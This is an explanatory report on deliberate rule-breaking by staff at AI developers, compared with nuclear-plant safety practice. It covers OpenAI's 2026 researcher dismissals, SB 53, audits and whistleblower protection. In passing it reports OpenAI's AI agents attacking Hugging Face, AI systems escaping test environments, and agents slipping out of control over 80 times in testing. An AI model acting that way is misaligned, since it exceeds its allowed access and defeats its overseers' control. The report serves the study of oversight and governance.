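The only measures ByteDance made public were sanctions, which were severe for a student and might deter other interns. The company may also have changed who can edit training code, or started keeping better records of edits, without announcing it. The alleged motive suggests that giving junior staff a fair way to contest decisions about resources could also help prevent sabotage. One alleged saboteur would be a weak reason to redesign a whole department, but it would take little effort to ask whether other interns had the same complaint.

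### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In its first statement, reported in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures.

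The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak and suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni says investigators named that person as Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

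On October 9, OpenAI published a longer statement, which Financial Express prints in full. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust that went beyond anything in the letter the researchers had published by then. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it forgave good-faith mistakes. It didn't describe the breach, and said it usually keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The company later alleged a "pattern of misconduct", again without public details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

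The researchers sent their letter to OpenAI's board and several of its safety committees. In it, they deny being The Information's source and say they don't believe their dealings with outsiders exceeded their mandate. They say they coordinated those dealings with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They argue that abrupt dismissals for unclear reasons will make colleagues afraid to speak. Balesni went further on social media, claiming that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

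Korbak and Balesni also give separate accounts. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR was investigating a July attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and had contracted Greenblatt to help. According to Scripps News, Korbak says OpenAI told him he had used unsanctioned channels, but he says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it.

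Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

### What the two sides disagree about

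The two sides agree that Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt and that Wang opened the email. They disagree about whether the researchers knowingly broke a rule.

OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say in their letter that the Hugging Face inquiry was unprecedented and that the company was working out its policies as it went. If they are right, Korbak could have used an unapproved channel without knowing that this was forbidden. Wang describes a slip, not a violation. But the case would be quite different if OpenAI has evidence that someone passed on model designs after a clear warning, and the public statements don't rule this out.

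Both OpenAI and the researchers have reasons to leave things out. The blogger Zvi, who is mostly sympathetic to the researchers, acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI may owe them some privacy and may want to avoid a legal dispute. The researchers have no reason to publish details that would hurt their case, and they say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled. As of late November 2026, no court or independent investigator seems to have examined the dismissals.

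In April 2024, OpenAI also dismissed researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. If OpenAI was right both times, the earlier dismissals didn't deter the later conduct; if the researchers were, staff still didn't know after two years what they could discuss with outsiders. A clearer written rule would have helped in either case.

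### Rules for talking to outsiders

The known response to the suspected leak was detection, through the inquiry and the phone checks, and a sanction. If Wang's account is correct, prevention would have been fairly easy in her case, because the company could have removed her access to the inbox when she asked.

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic, a rival developer, did this at around the same time, when it agreed to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. It told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. An employee who sent METR a model design could hardly claim not to know the rule, and one who discussed a failed safety test would have some protection from a later accusation.

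OpenAI then signed its own agreements on November 16 with four outside assessors, including METR and another evaluation group, Apollo Research. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, HeadTopics' repost of an NPR report, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can also ask to speak to other employees.

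According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The three dismissed researchers object that this structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

The approval list makes the boundary clearer and probably makes accidental disclosures rarer, but it also weakens detection. An employee who has seen colleagues skip a safety check may not want to tell an assessor who must first tell the employer. Wang raised a similar worry after the dismissals, saying that staff might be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on. Insiders who went outside the usual channels exposed the violations at Peach Bottom and TEPCO, so losing such reports could be serious.

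### Shortcuts that managers accepted

In the cases so far, a company accused its staff of breaking its rules. In September 2026 the New York Times reported a case in which staff instead asked OpenAI's executives for more safeguards, in an article that DT Next republished. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

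The Times saw the messages, so the evidence for this exchange is better than for most of the claims in the dismissal case. However, the employees are anonymous, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes all security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers found. He conceded "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development. As reported, his reply addressed the general criticism but not the emails.

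Outside researchers described similar treatment. In July, the security company Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer called it "pretty sad" that Hacktron's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another group's report of a serious flaw made no progress until one of its analysts contacted friends at OpenAI. A company that acts on outside reports only when the reporter has friends there will miss most of what outsiders find.

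These accounts differ from the staff cases because executives have the authority to decide how much monitoring a test needs. Their decision was a deliberate violation if they knew that a policy required more monitoring. If no policy did, the decision may have been reckless, but it broke no rule. The Times report doesn't establish which is true.

The remedies differ too. An audit can catch an employee who records a test that never happened. It would be much less useful against the decision in the emails, because the executives who would receive its report already knew about the problem, as the supervisor at Waterford did. Preventing such a decision would mean giving someone not responsible for the release schedule the power to delay a test until adequate monitoring was in place. Staff may also follow their managers' example, as the River Bend inquiry concluded staff there had.

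Several other claims concern OpenAI and its leaders, and none identifies a junior employee who broke a rule. A former user's lawsuit, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that chief executive Sam Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing for an earlier model, GPT-4o, into one week. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claims OpenAI broke its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

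The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. These are all allegations, but like the emails, they describe leaders putting the schedule ahead of safeguards.

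### Gaps in the public record

Outsiders usually learned of these cases from someone other than the company, and then depended on the company for much of the explanation.

| Case | How it became public | Who explained it | What outsiders still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February 2025 | Users read the prompt | An xAI cofounder | Whether the employee knew of a rule |
| xAI, May 2025 | Users saw strange answers | xAI | Who made the change and why |
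| ByteDance, 2024 | Social media posts | ByteDance | Whether its account is accurate |
| OpenAI dismissals, 2026 | A news report | Both sides | What the alleged breach of trust was |
| OpenAI test monitoring, 2026 | A news report | Anonymous employees and a spokesperson | Whether a policy required more monitoring |

A company that controls the explanation of an incident can protect itself by blaming one employee, which avoids questions about why its systems let one person change a product for everyone. It can also call a serious violation a mistake, or accuse an inconvenient employee of misconduct. There is no proof that xAI, ByteDance or OpenAI did any of these things, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if they had.

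Like the nuclear cases, the public AI cases are a biased sample. People noticed the changes to Grok because the public uses it all day. If an engineer signs off on a safety test without running it, users see nothing unusual unless the model later fails in a way the test would have caught. The public record therefore has no clear counterpart to the false fire watch log, although such violations could be common.

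All these cases come from three companies, but staff at Anthropic, Google or Meta may break just as many rules. A company can handle a violation privately, and the employee usually has good reason to keep quiet too. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that their AI systems escaped test environments, but those disclosures are about software rather than staff.

Even a state government has struggled to get information. In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. A similar count of deliberate violations by staff would be useful if it came with the number of records checked.

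## How far the lessons carry over to AI developers

An AI developer could copy much of what worked at nuclear plants. It could compare what staff record with evidence they can't edit, keep checking for years, and send the results to someone who will act on them. But these methods rely on conditions that nuclear plants largely have, such as detailed rules and a regulator that can shut down a reactor, and AI developers have only some of those conditions.

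### Is a nuclear plant a fair comparison?

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years, thinks AI companies should work more like nuclear plants or airports. He helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, its rules for handling dangerous model capabilities, and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In WBOI's radio interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gives the example of a tired aircraft mechanic who ticks the wrong box. Other safeguards keep the mistake from becoming a disaster, and he thinks AI companies don't yet have them. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

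Extra layers of checking help less when people skip a check on purpose than when they make an honest mistake, as Robinson's mechanic does. The extra layers can even encourage people to skip checks. The Sellafield workers who copied old measurements knew that a machine had already measured every pellet. Similarly, if three teams test an AI model before release, each may assume that the other two will catch whatever it misses. A developer that adds checks therefore also has to make sure that people carry out each one.

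*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is hard to monitor because it is software, that it changes very fast, that private companies lead its development, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is.

Many of these objections concern nuclear weapons and international control. An inspector can count missiles but can't easily see what software a rival country is running. An employer can check its own staff much more easily, because it owns the computers and nearly everything people do to software can leave a record. But the objection about speed applies fully to employers. Hatz found that writers on domestic safety regulation, who often compare AI with nuclear power, were fairly optimistic about adapting nuclear power's methods.

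In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) chose civil nuclear power as their model partly to avoid the objections about weapons. They also see a warning in Japan's system of nuclear governance before the Fukushima accident, which they say encouraged "strategic overlooking", where people followed formal procedures while ignoring uncomfortable facts. They want AI developers to document how they weighed risks as well as whether they completed the required steps.

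### Six conditions

The table compares the two industries on the conditions that matter most for preventing and detecting deliberate violations.

| Condition | US nuclear plants | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and stable rules | Detailed procedures, and licences the owner can't change alone | Each developer writes its own framework and can revise it |
| Records the worker cannot write | Door readers and alarms, if somebody uses them | Automatic logs of many software changes, but poor records of why people made them |
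| Regular sampling | Entergy's integrity audits, which it introduced voluntarily | Technically easy, but California's law doesn't require it |
| An outside body that can compel correction | The NRC can issue binding orders and shut a reactor | Penalties in California and wider powers over models in the EU |
| Protected reporting | Retaliation is illegal and can bring a fine | California protects some staff who report to certain people |
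| Authority to stop work | Operators can shut down the reactor | Each company decides who has it |

### Rules that leaders can rewrite

California's main law on advanced AI is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts developers' duties in the state's business code and protections for staff in its labour code.

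Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the law's main duties. Certain developers must publish a framework for managing risk, post a report before they release a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The largest developers must follow the framework they publish, so the state can now enforce what used to be a voluntary promise.

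The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks companies that sign it to write a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027.

These frameworks mostly cover how a company should judge its models, and give much less guidance on what an individual engineer must do day to day. A fire watch worker knows that the next round is due at 3 a.m., but a researcher who invents a new kind of test may not know whether an existing rule covers it, and next week's test may be different again. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October made a similar complaint about its policies on talking to outsiders.

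New rules also make it harder to tell whether a violation was deliberate. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI now requires engineers to use tougher security guardrails when they test AI systems. This is sensible after the summer's incidents, but someone who breaks a week-old rule may not have heard of it. Under Entergy's five tests, breaking it unknowingly wouldn't be a deliberate violation.

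A developer can avoid much of this problem by keeping a short list of fixed rules for work that doesn't vary. For example, nobody may change a live model without a second person's approval or sign off on a safety test that didn't run. These rules are easy for staff to learn and for an auditor to check.

Fixed rules don't help if executives can change them whenever they become inconvenient. OpenAI's 2025 preparedness framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An executive who amends a rule before acting, and then follows the new version, hasn't violated anything. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and give a reason, so outsiders can see the change but not prevent it.

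### Logs, locks and samples

AI developers have an advantage in record-keeping over plants that use paper logs, which can't easily stop a worker from signing a log early. Programmers use software that records each change to the code, who made it and when, and that can block any change until a second person approves it.

The logs are less likely to show why people made a decision. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, observe that software tools produce reproducible version histories automatically, while people record their reasons for changing a requirement only in ad hoc documents, if at all. An auditor could therefore establish that a safety test ran on Thursday and the model was released on Friday, but might find no record of why a manager thought a bad result was acceptable.

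Some staff may be able to alter the logs that record their own work. An engineer with administrator rights could delete an entry or approve her own change from a colleague's account. The company can reduce this risk by sending a copy of every log to a system run by a different team. The company then has to watch only the few people who control that system.

Sampling takes little work once the logs exist. Software can check every change for a second approval, which leaves auditors free to check what it can't, such as whether the second person read the change. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to check a random sample of staff records. An AI developer would have to choose to do this, as Entergy did with its audits, though probably under less pressure from a regulator.

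### Who can force a correction or stop the work

SB 53 lets California's Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. That is well above the NRC's base fine of $175,000 for a Level III violation at a reactor. But the law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue. By comparison, the shutdown at Peach Bottom cost its owner about $250 million.

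In its analysis, the California Legislature (2025) called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. In the November lawsuit against OpenAI, the Attorney General also asks the court for an injunction, which could require the company to change its practices. The NRC can issue an order without going to court first.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is more. These powers mainly concern models and the documents about them. They might expose a false test report, but they aren't routine checks on whether staff did the tests they signed for.

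The outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic are more like the NRC's inspectors because they can talk to staff. But they are there by agreement with the company, which limits what they can do if it ignores them.

Somebody inside the company also needs the power to stop unsafe work. US nuclear regulations require a plant's quality assurance staff to have enough independence from cost and schedule to do their job. The rule doesn't guarantee that independence, since Peach Bottom's owner still discouraged its quality assurance staff from criticising managers. SB 53 doesn't give an AI company's safety staff comparable independence. At OpenAI, the two employees who wanted better monitoring during tests had to ask executives, who put the schedule first.

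Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, recommend that a company's safety organisation have the authority to delay or halt a release, and that managers under pressure to ship be unable to overrule it. They also recommend requiring positive evidence of safety before each step towards a wider release, so that stopping doesn't require proof of danger.

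### Drift and the limits of culture

Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules and checks are enough by themselves. They borrow the idea of normalisation of deviance from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen erosion in the rubber seals of the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe. The people who approved the final launch sincerely believed it was safe.

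Barkett and colleagues attribute this kind of drift to four causes: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, divisions within the organisation that keep safety information from decision-makers, and oversight that loses its independence. They argue that all four are present at AI companies. For example, a developer that has released five models without a disaster may take this as evidence that its tests are good enough for the sixth, even though the sixth can do much more.

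The deterrence model doesn't fit this kind of drift, because a higher chance of getting caught won't change staff's behaviour if they sincerely think a weakened test is adequate. A compliance audit will find nothing wrong if managers have formally approved the weaker test.

Drift can also involve breaking rules, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they write that it works through following rules "rather than rule-breaking". In their own account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had used informal workarounds for small faults until their practice was far from the written procedures. An auditor could have noticed the gap by comparing the two. Audits can catch drift while the written rule stays the same, but they are much less useful once leaders have changed the rule to match the practice.

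Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove AI companies are drifting. They chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can't show how many organisations drift without a disaster. Frequent changes to safety policies might also mean that companies are learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking what came before each change, since changes that follow new safety findings point to learning, while loosening after a competitor's release points to drift. SB 53's publication rule should let researchers collect the dates for this comparison in California.

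In Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*, Robinson argues that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, to culture. But he found culture very hard to change from within. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026), he thought he should have stayed and fought for a different approach, but the company was moving so fast that this was nearly impossible.

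Kroll and colleagues, following Susan Silbey, warn against treating culture as something a company can install. A good culture may make a junior employee willing to object to a launch, but whether her objection stops it depends on whether managers have already decided to accept a short-term loss in such cases. Appointing an official critic isn't enough either, because experiments with assigned devil's advocates have found limited effects when colleagues see the dissent as a formality.

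Kroll and colleagues prefer an example from the technology industry. Teams that keep large websites running often have an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. If a service promises to be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the team can delay new features until it is stable again. Leaders can often overrule this, but the team's culture deliberately makes that difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

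An AI developer could treat rule-breaking by staff the way an error budget treats outages, and agree in advance to delay a launch if an audit finds too many violations. This commitment would be harder to sustain than an error budget, because a skipped safety test may cost the company nothing for years, while an outage costs it money at once. Kroll and colleagues expect that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment will have to come from outside, for example through regulation.

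### Illustration: a second unauthorised change to a live model

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company bypasses the review process in March and changes the instructions that the company's live chatbot follows. The company reprimands her and sends everyone a reminder. In September, another engineer does the same thing.

Managers first find out how often changes go live without the required review. Staff made 10,000 changes to live models over the past year, and auditors pick 1,000 of them at random. Of these, 30, or 3%, went live without a second person opening and approving the final text. That suggests about 300 such changes in the whole year, and managers had heard of two. In 24 of the 30 cases, the engineer was working at night or at a weekend, when no reviewer was on duty, and used an emergency account. In the other six, a reviewer was available.

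The 24 look like situational violations, so the company puts a reviewer on call at all hours. It also closes the emergency account and adds a prevention control that keeps new instructions out of the live system until two people have approved the exact text. This control applies to executives too. In an emergency, one person can still restore an earlier approved version, which stops the harm without adding anything new.

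An administrator might switch off the lock, or it might fail, so a separate program serves as a detection control. Every ten minutes, it compares the instructions the live model is receiving with the last approved version. If they differ, it alerts a safety team that doesn't report to the people in charge of launches. The team can restore the approved version without asking anyone. Such a program should also catch old instructions that come back by accident, which xAI said happened with Grok in July 2025.

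Two friends could still approve each other's changes without reading them, so each month auditors check a random 10% of changes in the same way as in the first sample. They also ask some reviewers to explain what they approved, and count those results separately because the first sample didn't include interviews. To test the auditors, a manager secretly plants 20 false approvals over the year. If the auditors find 16 of them, they are probably missing about a fifth of the real ones too.

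Before the year begins, the managers write down that success means no more than 10 unreviewed changes among the 1,000 that the auditors check. If the true rate stayed at 3%, the chance of such a low count would be under 1 in 10,000. The first sample may have overstated the problem, but even if the true rate had been 2% all along, the chance would be only about 1%. If the new controls cut the rate to 0.5%, the company would have about a 99% chance of passing.

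Waiting to see whether a third case is discovered would be a much weaker test, because even if cases were still being found at an average of two a year, there would be about a one in seven chance of a year without any.

Staff might also take their shortcuts elsewhere, as officials in the Indonesian villages may have done. So the auditors should sample some changes that the lock doesn't cover, such as adjustments to the filters that block dangerous answers. If the company fails its test, it delays the next launch until it has found out why, as it agreed at the start.

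This approach suits changes to a live model because they are frequent and similar, and each can be compared with an approved version. There is no approved version to consult when deciding whether a worrying test result should delay a release, so the company has to rely more on written reasons, people with the power to say no, and staff who are willing to speak up.

### How monitoring can silence people

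Monitoring can deter employees from reporting violations as well as from committing them. The logs that show who changed a live model can also show who opened a confidential safety report, and messages on work accounts can show who has been talking to an outside evaluator. An employee who wants to report a skipped test usually has little to gain personally, so even a small risk of dismissal may keep her quiet.

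OpenAI had reasons to worry about its secrets. The dismissals came just weeks after the arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive discussions in one of its meeting rooms, according to the Free Press Journal. The BBC understands that the three researchers weren't fired for raising safety concerns, according to KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*. OpenAI has said the same, but the researchers fear the dismissals will discourage open disagreement, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

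Both sides could be right, because a company can dismiss someone for a good reason and still frighten everyone else. According to The Standard, Tomek Korbak wrote publicly on September 11 that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed him less than three weeks later. Colleagues who remember that post can't tell from the company's public statements which of his actions it found unacceptable, so their safest course is to talk to outsiders as little as possible.

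SB 53 offers whistleblowers some protection. According to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a developer can't use a policy or contract to stop employees from disclosing information if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Because a large developer must follow its published framework, skipping a test that the framework requires could count as such a violation.

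The law protects an employee only if she reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, someone with authority over her at the company, or an authorised investigator there. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR aren't on the list. The law also covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who notices a forged test result may not qualify. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law but credits it with protecting internal reports, recognising the need for a secure channel and requiring companies to post employees' rights.

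The EU code asks companies to promote a healthy attitude to risk. The signs it lists include reminding staff of the whistleblower policy every year, no retaliation, and anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. Some developers have their own procedures. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches of it to a designated officer. Entergy's experience showed that a company also has to look for trends in the reports.

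Barkett and colleagues propose that companies record every formal safety objection, answer it in writing, and pass it to someone outside the chain of managers who are under pressure to release the product. They also recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and others in aviation send their reports to NASA, which doesn't enforce the rules, and a pilot who reports a violation can usually avoid a penalty, but only if the violation wasn't deliberate. The same limit would be sensible for AI developers, provided they fully protect people who report somebody else's deliberate violation.

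A company can also restrict how it uses its own logs. It could require approval from someone outside management before anyone searches staff messages for the source of a safety report, and audit those searches at random like any other sensitive work. If staff reports fall after new monitoring begins, an anonymous survey could help show whether staff have seen fewer problems or become afraid to report them.

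The controls in the illustration need very little of this surveillance. Nobody has to read an employee's messages to lock a live model or to run a program that checks which instructions the model receives. A developer that wants fewer violations without losing its whistleblowers should put such controls in place first, and search private conversations only when it has specific evidence against someone.
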